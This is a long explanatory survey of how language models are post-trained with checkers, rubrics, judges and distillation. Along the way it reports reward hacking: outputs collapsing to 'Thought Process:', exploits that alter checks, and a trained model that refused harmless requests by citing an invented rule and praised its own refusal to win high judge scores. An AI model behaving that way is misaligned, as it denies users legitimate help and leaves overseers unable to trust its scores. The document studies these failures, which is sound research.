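A language model used as a checker can recognise that "11/2" and "5.5" are the same number, which a program that matches text can miss. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training, so rewards rose without a matching improvement in the trained model. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as a correct answer.

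Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared the two kinds of checker in training. They also tried a combination in which a small language model rechecks some of the answers that the rules reject. The rechecks provide an estimate of the FNR, which the training program uses to correct its updates. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

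| Model | Before training | Rules | Language model as judge | Rules, rechecks and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

Rules beat the language model every time, and when the language model was the judge, the Llama model ended up worse than it had started. Rechecking without the correction scored lower than plain rules for three of the four models, so the correction made the combination useful.

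The correction gives every accepted rollout a weight equal to the false negative rate (FNR) and every rejected one a weight of FNR − 1. With an FNR of 20%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Correct rollouts pass 80% of the time, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the check rejects every wrong rollout, each one gets a weight of −0.8. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely without penalising correct ones on average, so correct answers become more likely.

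This method works if the error rate is roughly the same for all correct answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues also found improvements when the error rate depended on the answer's format. But Gupta and Joshi note that the method failed in another study, where the reference answers were the model's own mistakes. They also note that nobody has tested it against errors that a model can exploit.

### Errors in widely used sets

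Even carefully selected sets of problems contain many faulty checks. SWE-bench Verified is used to evaluate how well models repair real software. In an audit by Rajan (2026), an automated attacker searched for wrong repairs that would pass the tests and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The figure was at least 25% for R2E-Gym, a set of similar tasks that developers use for training.

These figures measure how many tasks have a weakness, not how often an ordinary model would find it. With one attempt per task, the attacker succeeded on 18.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

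Gupta and Joshi give comparable figures for other sets:

- In HumanEval, an evaluation set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong.
- The original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests reject, though only about half of these programs are really wrong.
- About 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a training set that marks individual steps in mathematical solutions as right or wrong.
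- An audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs produced 4,833 findings. Some problems were trivial to prove because of a badly written statement, and others were impossible.

A mistake in an evaluation set gives a model the wrong score but doesn't change the model. In a training set, the same mistake becomes part of the signal the model learns from. If developers train and evaluate with similar tests, the evaluation may reward the same errors that training did.

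### When models write the tests

People can't write tests for hundreds of thousands of programming problems, so developers often have a teacher model write the problems, solutions and tests. They then use the solutions that pass the tests for supervised fine-tuning of a student model. The tests therefore limit which solutions the student sees, and Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) call this limit a "verification ceiling" in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. If the tests reject every unusual solution, the student sees only the usual ones, however many the teacher writes.

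In one study, programmers reviewed model-written tests for 300 Python problems and judged only 21% of the tests to be both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but missed important cases, as a test suite for a median function would if it used only odd-length lists. The programmers also wrote their own tests. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed the junior programmers' tests. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was only 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

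To measure the effect on training, Gureja and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 solutions, varying how the solutions were selected and keeping the other training data the same. Better tests raised the student's average pass@1. It rose by about 3 points when the test-writing model also saw a candidate solution and was asked to cover neglected cases, and by another point when that model saw several solutions and was asked for tests that at least one of them would fail.

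Adding more tests of the same quality was less useful. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised pass@1 by about 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. If each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a correct solution, 90% of correct solutions pass one test but only 66% pass all four. Hard problems were affected most, which matters because, in a separate comparison, a model trained on a set with more hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on a set with more easy problems.

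The same loss of hard problems may be why Guha's team saw no clear benefit from filtering. To isolate the effect of correctness, Gureja and colleagues compared training on solutions that did well on the tests with training on solutions to the same problems that failed nearly all of them. The better solutions gave a score 3 points higher, so correctness still mattered when the problems were the same.

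Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of the tests usually worked better than requiring solutions to pass every test, but this depended on good tests. With the simplest tests, a more lenient threshold lowered the score on a difficult benchmark by half a point, because it mainly let in more wrong programs.

### What repairs cost

Writing more tests is the obvious remedy, but each test adds computation to every rollout, and Zhang's stronger suite had about 34 times as many tests per task as the original. Automatically written tests can also be wrong, and they produced many false alarms in that experiment. Repairing only the worst suites may take less work. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted fairly well where false positives would appear in training,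 and Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of those false positives. But the method requires a stronger suite for comparison, which a developer may not have.

A second checker can reduce false negatives. One system in Gupta and Joshi's review sends rejected answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This rechecking improved scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. It can also introduce false positives, and the study doesn't report how many.

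Developers can also keep some tests out of training and use them to monitor the model. If the reward keeps rising while the pass rate on these held-out tests stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the check. However, holding tests out may make the best ones unavailable as a reward, and detecting an exploit doesn't remove it.

Another option, which takes more resources, is to use a trusted check for some of the training. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using the correct check once every ten steps was enough to make most plateaus temporary, so that learning was only delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it every other step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that triggered the error and combined it with correct reasoning, so the problem could return if the trusted check were withdrawn.

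Preventing exploits that change the check requires better security. Gupta and Joshi describe one project that reduced the exploit rate in agent tasks from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of honest success. In another, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable coding tasks for $3.60. The repairs are cheap, but they fix only known weaknesses, and developers have to repeat them for each environment.

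When the reference answers themselves were wrong, having people check them again was the only remedy in the review that worked. This takes expert time, so it is hard to do on a large scale. In the review of 300 programming problems, junior programmers examined and extended the tests, and two senior programmers checked their work. Reviewing all 70,000 solutions in one of Gureja's training sets this way would take over 230 times as much work, so developers are more likely to audit a sample and fix the kinds of error they find.

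## What judges work that cannot be executed?

A test suite cannot grade an essay, a piece of advice or a research plan, or check whether an explanation of the median would make sense to a beginner. For such work, people usually set the criteria and a language model applies them. The training signal then comes partly from human judgement and partly from a teacher model, so it can contain the errors of both.

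### Principles in place of labels

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of model-written data for RLHF. People write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model applies them in two stages:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in the light of a principle from the list, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the last version becomes an example for SFT.
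2. A model reads two answers to the same prompt, together with one or more principles, and picks the better answer. These choices replace human comparisons in the rest of the RLHF process.

The second stage led to a wider family of methods called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Their main attraction is their low cost. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs $1 or more from a person, sometimes above $10, and less than a cent from a model.

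AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In some studies that Lambert cites, the best results came from sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

### A rubric with three items

Unlike a constitution, which contains general principles, a rubric can list what a good response to one prompt should contain. In late 2024 and 2025, developers began using rubric scores as rewards to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. A model often writes the rubrics too. Lambert reproduces one set of instructions for this, in which the model must write 7 to 20 criteria based on a science question and a reference answer. Useful features get a weight from 1 to 5, and common mistakes get −1 or −2.

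Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a beginner what a median is", and the rubric has three items:

- **Weight 5:** says that the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two.
- **Weight 3:** works through an example with numbers.
- **Weight −2:** confuses the median with the mean.

A judge decides which items apply to each response. One simple way to get a reward is to add up the weights of those items and divide by 8, the highest possible total. With four rollouts, GRPO would then calculate these advantages:

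| Response | Items that apply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Even case, example | 1.00 | +1.45 |
| B | Even case | 0.63 | +0.29 |
| C | Example | 0.38 | −0.48 |
| D | Example, confusion with mean | 0.13 | −1.26 |

As with partial credit for unit tests, the group would provide a signal even without response A. But a single verdict can change the result substantially. If the judge wrongly decides that C covers the even case, C's advantage rises to +0.87 and B's falls to −0.17. Training then discourages a correct explanation and reinforces one with a gap. The score also reflects only the listed criteria, so a response could meet both positive ones, make a false claim about something else and still score 1.

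Some criteria are close to executable checks, while others depend on the judge's taste. Lambert gives a rubric for a museum exhibit that contains both kinds. One item requires exactly five artefacts, which a program could almost count, and another requires the response to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery".

### Judges that reason before they score

The reward models in classic RLHF read a response and output a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score. Developers can train it with reinforcement learning if they have known verdicts for it to match.

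In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to judge answers to mathematics problems. The correct answers were expressions too complicated for a rule-based program to match reliably. The researchers first had Qwen3-1.7B, the small model they wanted to improve, write 16 answers to each problem, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each one right or wrong. They then kept a balanced set of 18,774 examples and used GRPO to train the judge, which earned a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched GPT-OSS-120B's label.

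In the second stage, the judge's scores became the reward for the small model. It trained on 3,000 problems, and the judge saw no reference answers. The final tests did have known answers:

| Source of reward | Five mathematics competitions | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| AceMath, a scalar reward model for mathematics | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| The small model as its own judge | 38.8 | 17.8 |
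| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| 32B judge without the extra training | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| 32B judge with the extra training | 43.4 | 18.8 |

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from using a large reasoning judge, and the first stage added only 1.5 points more. The method also depends on teacher models more than the phrase "training on checkable tasks" suggests, because a model supplied the labels.

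Aggarwal's team then used the same approach with 1,000 open-ended chat prompts. They report higher win rates than with a scalar reward model, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 picked the winners. The evidence from mathematics is therefore stronger than the evidence from open-ended work, which most needs a judge.

Reasoning judges need a lot of compute. In one set of experiments, they used as many processors as the model being trained. Comparing responses takes more compute than scoring them separately. For eight rollouts, separate scoring takes 8 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Aggarwal and colleagues also describe a scheme that takes 14 calls because it only compares one randomly chosen rollout with each of the others.

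### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it used a generative reward model in training its specialists. Where checking is easy, DeepSeek still relies on rules and test cases. For everything else, it made four changes to the usual RLHF recipe:

- It dropped scalar reward models.
- It assembled training data guided by rubrics.
- It made the model in training the judge of its own rollouts, and used reinforcement learning to improve its judging along with its answers.
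- It collected only a small, varied set of human annotations.

DeepSeek reasons that a model that gets better at solving problems can apply the same skill to assessing solutions. The company claims this makes the scores "highly robust" and gives better performance with few annotations, because the model can generalise from them.

The description of the method includes no experiment that isolates the effect of any of these changes. A fair test would keep the data the same and compare the model's own verdicts with those of a separate judge, or vary the number of annotations. DeepSeek doesn't report how many annotations it used or explain how it rewards a good verdict.

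In Aggarwal's experiments, the small model improved by 3.6 points in mathematics when it judged itself, less than half its improvement with the trained 32-billion-parameter judge. However, the small model had no training as a judge, and DeepSeek's models are far larger. The result is evidence that self-judging can work, but it is also a reason to prefer a stronger judge when one exists, though a developer at the frontier may not have one.

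### Noisy people and biased models

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Averaging many labels reduces noise but not bias. If 25 people each independently pick the better of two explanations 70% of the time, their majority vote will be right 98% of the time. A model that always prefers the longer explanation will give the same verdict 25 times, and a student model trained on its verdicts will learn to write longer explanations.

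This rule of thumb has exceptions on both sides. The people who checked programs for Wen, Zhong and colleagues largely made the same mistakes. Models can be noisy too. When Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

Several biases of model judges are well known:

- **Order.** A judge may favour whichever response comes first or second, which is why Aggarwal's team ran each comparison both ways round.
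- **Length and style.** AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with a model as judge, has a version of its score that corrects for length, and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, has one that corrects for style.
- **Own outputs.** Lambert cites research in which models preferred their own responses to those of other models.

A judge's bias towards its own work is an obvious worry when a model judges itself, but the effect is unclear. In GRPO, all the rollouts in a group come from the same model, so the judge can't favour its own work over another model's. It might still favour the rollouts most like its usual writing, and training would then make the model's output less varied.

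### Training against a judge

A judge's bias that barely affects an evaluation can grow when a model trains against that judge for hundreds of steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The "gold" judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on these scores, trained models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the trained models' responses.

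Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. The table shows how closely each agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and what happened to the gold score in training:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
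| 4B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Stays low or falls |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Agreement poorly predicted how well a judge would resist exploitation. Rubrics raised agreement, but the models still learned to exploit the judge. A larger score-only judge delayed the resulting decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

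The last two rows make reasoning judges look more successful than they were. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all 100 responses they inspected. The gold judge gave such responses high scores, and rewriting its instructions to warn against them didn't help.

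The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, where GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained against a judge that compared responses, learned a different trick and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, even with the benchmark's correction for style. Approval from a second model judge is therefore weak evidence that a response is good, since both judges may have the same weakness.

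Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar gap between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness when judges compared mathematical answers with a reference. One small specialised judge agreed with people on 82.7% of 168 disputed answers, but training with it lowered a model's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 95.2%, and training with it raised the score to 31.8. A rule-based checker raised it only to 16.3. Rules did better than a model judge in the experiments by Cai, Wang and colleagues, but that advantage doesn't extend to answers this complicated.

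A judge also doesn't constrain what it can't see. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that was trained against a judge that read only the final answers, while a separate reward favoured short reasoning. As the judge's score improved, the average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero. The developers recommend penalising length only outside a permitted range. They also tried mixing in prompts with executable checks, aiming for 70% judged prompts and 30% checked ones, but this failed too. Filtering had changed the proportions, so the model never trained on the intended mix.

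### Keeping the judge up to date

One response to over-optimisation is to correct the judge as the model changes. Ye and Benton did this for stories and research plans. Their judge was a copy of the model being trained (Qwen3-8B for stories, Claude Haiku 4.5 for plans), and a Claude Opus model stood in for the human expert. They measured the method's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

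To train with rubrics, the researchers repeatedly paused training, collected the expert's written feedback on new responses, and had the expert model use it to improve the rubric. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the improvement from direct training with about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly a fiftieth of the number direct training needed. Nearly all of that gain came before the second rubric. Later rubrics corrected the judge only briefly, and the model soon scored close to the maximum they allowed. For research plans, rubrics did no better than a simple grading instruction.

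Fine-tuning the judge on the feedback worked better. For stories, 3,000 expert judgements at the start and 1,500 more per update recovered about 80%, while 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more per update recovered everything. For research plans, the smaller amounts were enough to recover everything.

Judges trained on written comments alone did as well as those also trained on the expert's scores. A judge trained only on scores failed within 200 steps of every update, even with the larger amount of data. Without comments explaining why a story fails, a judge given only a score of 62 may learn to rely on length or some other feature that happens to correlate with good stories.

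The researchers ran each method only once or twice. A human expert might also be less consistent than Claude Opus and would take longer to write 3,000 reviews.

A judge can gather its own evidence when it evaluates agents that operate software. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ProRe, a system in which the judge breaks its evaluation into small tasks and has an agent carry them out in the live environment. For example, the judge could have that agent open a calendar to check whether a meeting was booked. Another system, SmartSnap, requires the agent doing the work to collect screenshots that prove it finished. Both systems make part of the judgement more like an executable check, but only for work that leaves a visible trace.

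### Where the human work goes

When a model applies the criteria, people no longer have to read every response. They work instead on the principles, rubrics, tasks, environments and tests of the judge, which many responses share. For example, human labels on the 168 disputed answers helped the researchers choose a judge for a training set of 248,000 problems, and no person had to grade the rollouts for those problems.

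Writing rubrics and constitutions saves labour compared with judging each response, but each mistake affects more of the training signal. Misjudging one explanation of the median spoils a single comparison, while a rubric that omits the case of an even number of values spoils every verdict on that prompt. A badly worded principle in a constitution can affect the whole model.

Yang and colleagues point out that generated tasks are useful only if they are varied, solvable and relevant, and that actions in an artificial environment must have the same consequences as in the real one. They also warn that a model, its task generator and its judge can adapt to one another without the model improving by any independent standard. Someone outside this training loop therefore has to keep checking the results.

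The size of the shift is hard to measure. Ye and Benton's figures show how many judgements a developer might save, but they leave out the hours spent designing the tasks and writing the first instructions. DeepSeek's "minimal set" of annotations could mean hundreds or tens of thousands.

### Is the judge the new ceiling?

A model, like a person, may recognise better work than it can produce. The small model that improved by judging itself is direct evidence of this. A judge can also be more useful than the model that labelled its training data. Aggarwal's judge was trained on labels from GPT-OSS-120B, yet the student did better with that judge than with GPT-OSS-120B itself, probably because the trained judge had specialised in the student's mistakes.

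A fixed judge seems to limit how much a model can improve. In Liu's experiments, the models eventually got nearly the maximum score from whichever judge they were trained against. After that, the judge gave their responses almost the same score, and the remaining differences had little to do with quality. Ye and Benton saw the same thing happen with their rubrics. Updating the judge raised the limit, but each update used new information from a stronger model.

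It is still an open question what can judge a model that is already as good as any available judge. DeepSeek is betting that the model's judging and answering can improve together. Developers can test this in mathematics against known answers, but for writing or advice they need another judge, and Liu's Llama model fooled two judges that were much stronger than it was. Until people have read a good sample of the responses, a rising score could mean either that the model has improved or that it has become better at fooling the judge.

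## Why do recipes imitate first and check later?

Post-training usually starts with imitation because examples from a stronger model are cheap. A model also learns little from a check until some of its rollouts pass. Checks come later because imitation stops helping once the model matches its teacher. How much a developer should spend on each therefore depends largely on whether a stronger teacher exists.

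### Bits per signal

Information theory offers a rough way to compare the sources. Its unit is the bit, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. A check's verdict on a rollout that passes with probability p carries, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.72 when it is 0.2, and 0.08 when it is 0.01. On a problem that the model almost never solves, nearly every verdict is the expected fail, so the developer pays for a full rollout and learns almost nothing.

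A comparison also provides at most one bit of information, and less when people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers each chose the more popular response about 84% of the time. If either response was equally likely to be the more popular one, a single labeller's choice provided only about 0.37 bits of information about which response was more popular.

A teacher supplies information at every token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of Alibaba models with a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so one token could carry up to 17 bits. Most carry far less, because the student could already predict them. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 carries 0.15 bits. But responses are long. The examples in the main SFT set described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) averaged 5,355 tokens, so even 0.1 bits per token would add up to more than 500 bits per response. A teacher that reveals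 its whole distribution provides even more information, since the student also learns which other tokens would have been acceptable.

According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per rollout, while distillation teaches a number that grows with the rollout's length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this argument "compelling", but it compares only upper limits. Many of the bits in a teacher's text specify wording, and a teacher's mistake can carry as many bits as a good idea, whereas the single bit from a sound test suite is about correctness.

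Thinking Machines also measured the effect of denser feedback. They trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as a teacher for the original base model. Distillation reached the teacher's score in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Overall, distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

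Both runs started from the same model and ended at about the same performance, so the difference is mostly in the feedback. But reinforcement learning had already found the strategy that the distillation run copied, an advantage that a new project lacks. Thinking Machines compare this to science, where finding a result takes much longer than explaining it. They say reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search, which a student can skip by learning from a teacher.

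### What the signals cost

Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, and a model's less than a cent. DeepSeek's accounts also give costs for examples and checks, assuming that an hour on one graphics processor (a GPU hour) costs $2. Creating the SFT data for R1 took 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000, for about 805,000 examples, which is about 1.2 cents each. The true cost is somewhat higher because DeepSeek reused some examples from an earlier model and paid people to verify others.

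Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned from checks without any SFT, took 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000. It used 512 rollouts per update for 10,400 updates, so each rollout cost about 3.8 cents, including the update. Matching an answer against a reference costs next to nothing, so the money goes on generating thousands of tokens for each result.

A low price per label doesn't help if more training on those labels soon stops improving the model. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used its preference-based reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance at competitive programming fell.

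### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The Qwen team compared a teacher with checks directly. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on teacher-written text, then continued from that point either with reinforcement learning or with on-policy distillation. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions:

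| Training | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@64 | GPQA-Diamond | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0 | 90.0 | 55.6 | none |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gained 19.4 points on AIME, compared with 12.6 for reinforcement learning, and took a tenth of the time. The pass@64 scores fit the idea that a teacher can give a model new solutions, while checks make it more likely to produce solutions it can already find, but the difference is only one problem out of 30.

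The 1,800 hours also exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Qwen's largest model, which has 235 billion parameters and served as one of the teachers, had improved from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME through reinforcement learning on checked problems. The small model needed less compute because it could learn from a teacher that had already been trained this way. The method still saved Qwen compute overall, because it used the same method for six smaller models and could reuse the teacher for all of them.

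DeepSeek found the same ordering with a simpler method. It fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on R1's 800,000 examples, without grading the students' own tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that these students outperformed the smaller models DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) adds that the 32-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematical reasoning. Distillation did better partly because R1 was much larger than its students and could solve problems they couldn't.

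In October 2025, Thinking Machines estimated the computation needed in a similar case. Their 8-billion-parameter student had trained on answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024, and they compared two ways of raising the score to 70%. On-policy distillation needed about 150 steps, while more SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts in total. Distillation used about a thirtieth of the computation that SFT would have, counting both the teacher's and the student's, or about a ninth if the teacher's answers already existed, as they do in some public datasets.

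The figure of 2 million prompts is an extrapolation that assumes scores would have kept rising along the same curve. Thinking Machines didn't run reinforcement learning for this comparison either. They took Qwen's figure of 17,920 hours and judged it roughly equal to the compute needed for the extra SFT. The ratios are therefore less certain than Qwen's own measurements, though both support the same conclusion.

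### Skipping imitation

Recipes start with imitation partly because it is cheap, at about a cent per example. It also has to come before checks because a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts if all of them fail. Imitation can raise the pass rate until most groups contain a success.

R1-Zero is the best-known test of skipping the imitation step. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, and went straight to reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple format. DeepSeek suspected that human examples would restrict the model to human ways of reasoning, and that such examples often leave out steps like checking one's work.

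This worked very well in mathematics. R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of its answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Its responses grew longer without any reward for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, which DeepSeek interprets as the model learning to re-examine its work.

The starting score helps to explain the success. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 93% of the time, so V3-Base had plenty of correct answers to learn from. It had also learned by imitation during pretraining, on text that contained a lot of mathematics and code and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek credits this material with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions. R1-Zero therefore shows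 that a strong base model can do without SFT, but not that checks can replace imitation.

R1-Zero's faults were in areas its reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it gave final answers without explaining them. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit.

### What the cold start fixed

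For R1, DeepSeek added a cold start, a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. Making the examples took all three sources:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems.
2. Programs kept the solutions that had correct answers and were reasonably readable.
3. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model used these as a pattern for rewriting the rest, and people verified the results.

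DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and trained it on the new examples. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and Arena-Hard measures how often a model judge prefers the responses:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After the cold start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
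| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The cold start used a few thousand examples to raise the model's mathematics score from 15.6 to 59.0. This was still well below R1-Zero's score, but the gain was about 70% of what R1-Zero had needed 10,400 updates to achieve. The examples also produced most of the gain in following instructions, which later reinforcement learning hardly changed. All of R1's own training took 41,000 GPU hours, less than half of R1-Zero's total, though this reduction depended on already having R1-Zero to write the examples.

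The cold start didn't permanently stop language mixing. DeepSeek tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples, and the model gradually mixed languages more in its reasoning during reinforcement learning. An extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language stopped the increase but made the model slightly worse at coding. If the reward doesn't measure a habit, reinforcement learning can gradually undo it, however well SFT taught it.

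Imitation may also have left the final model worse at some tasks. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8, but lower on CNMO (78.8 against 88.1) and GPQA-Diamond (71.5 against 75.8). The cold start, the language reward and the later training on general tasks are all possible causes, and DeepSeek's stage-by-stage scores can't separate their effects.

### How much imitation is too much?

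The Qwen team kept the cold start for their largest models small so that it would not limit the reinforcement learning that followed. They wanted it to teach basic patterns of reasoning with as few examples and training steps as possible, without pushing for high scores. They then chose 3,995 new problems that were as hard as possible but still within the reach of the model after its cold start. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised the model's AIME score from 70.1 to 85.1 in only 170 steps.

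A model's score after SFT can be a poor guide to its score after RLVR. Suppose a light round of SFT leaves a model solving each of two kinds of problem 30% of the time. A heavier round, with examples mostly of one kind, leaves it solving that kind 70% of the time and the other 0.1%. The heavier round gives a higher average, 35% instead of 30%. But with groups of 16 attempts, the lightly trained model gets a useful mix of passes and failures on both kinds nearly every time, so RLVR can improve both. The heavily trained model gets a useful mix on the neglected kind only 1.6% of the time, and will probably finish close to 50% overall.

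Two controlled studies support parts of this argument. In the 2026 study of the synergy between SFT, RLVR and on-policy distillation, a stage could raise the current score but weaken the next stage. In *Select and Improve*, the models never gained the reasoning strategy that their SFT had left out. The number of examples seems to matter less than what they crowd out, since more examples that covered both strategies would have helped those models.

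Reversing the order creates a different problem, because SFT can damage abilities the model gained from reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines took Qwen3-8B, which had already finished post-training, and fine-tuned it on internal company documents. Its knowledge of the company improved from 18% to 43%, but its IF-Eval score fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing in 30% chat data kept the IF-Eval score at 79%, but no mixture they tried prevented the drop completely.

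Instruction following also declined when Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on text the model had written itself, so new subject matter wasn't the only cause. Thinking Machines suggests that any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's real distribution, so training on it moves the model a little. The remaining samples then no longer match the model, and the errors accumulate.

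On-policy distillation did much less harm. With the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, it brought the model trained on the 70–30 mixture back to 83% on IF-Eval and raised the model's knowledge score from 36% to 41%. The case for imitating first therefore applies mainly to SFT, since a teacher that grades the student's own rollouts can be useful much later.

### Without a stronger teacher

Once a student model matches its teacher, it can learn little more by imitation. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert says that SFT is a very efficient foundation, and that a model can then learn much more through reinforcement learning, especially on harder problems. Reinforcement learning also lets the model learn from its own mistakes, which SFT can't do. But he thinks developers can still make great models mostly with SFT, since the field moves so fast. A developer who is behind will often have a stronger teacher to copy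 by the time their model matches the current one.

In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri reports scores after each training stage for a small Llama 3.2 model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 2% to 34% in mid-training on text full of worked reasoning. SFT and preference tuning together added only about 3 points, and 400 steps of RLVR on mathematics then raised accuracy to 72%. IF-Eval scores were about 15% after mid-training, 46% after SFT, up to 61% after preference tuning and 57% after RLVR. Each stage mostly improved the skills its training signal covered. Siri ran the stages in only one order, so the results don't show that another order would have been worse. More SFT data might also have raised the mathematics score further.

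Microsoft AI (2026) trained a large model, MAI-Thinking-1, without distilling from any other company's models, and reports a score of 97.0% on AIME 2025. According to Interconnects, the developers trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning, combined them using SFT on their reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning again. The final model was trained by imitation before it was trained on checks, but the text it imitated came from models already trained on checks.

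R1 has a similar history, because R1-Zero generated the solutions for R1's cold start. Both projects used checks before imitation as well as after it. "Imitate first" accurately describes one model's training, but someone has to search for better solutions before a model can imitate them. Companies with access to a stronger model can leave that search to its developer.

### Dividing labels between people and models

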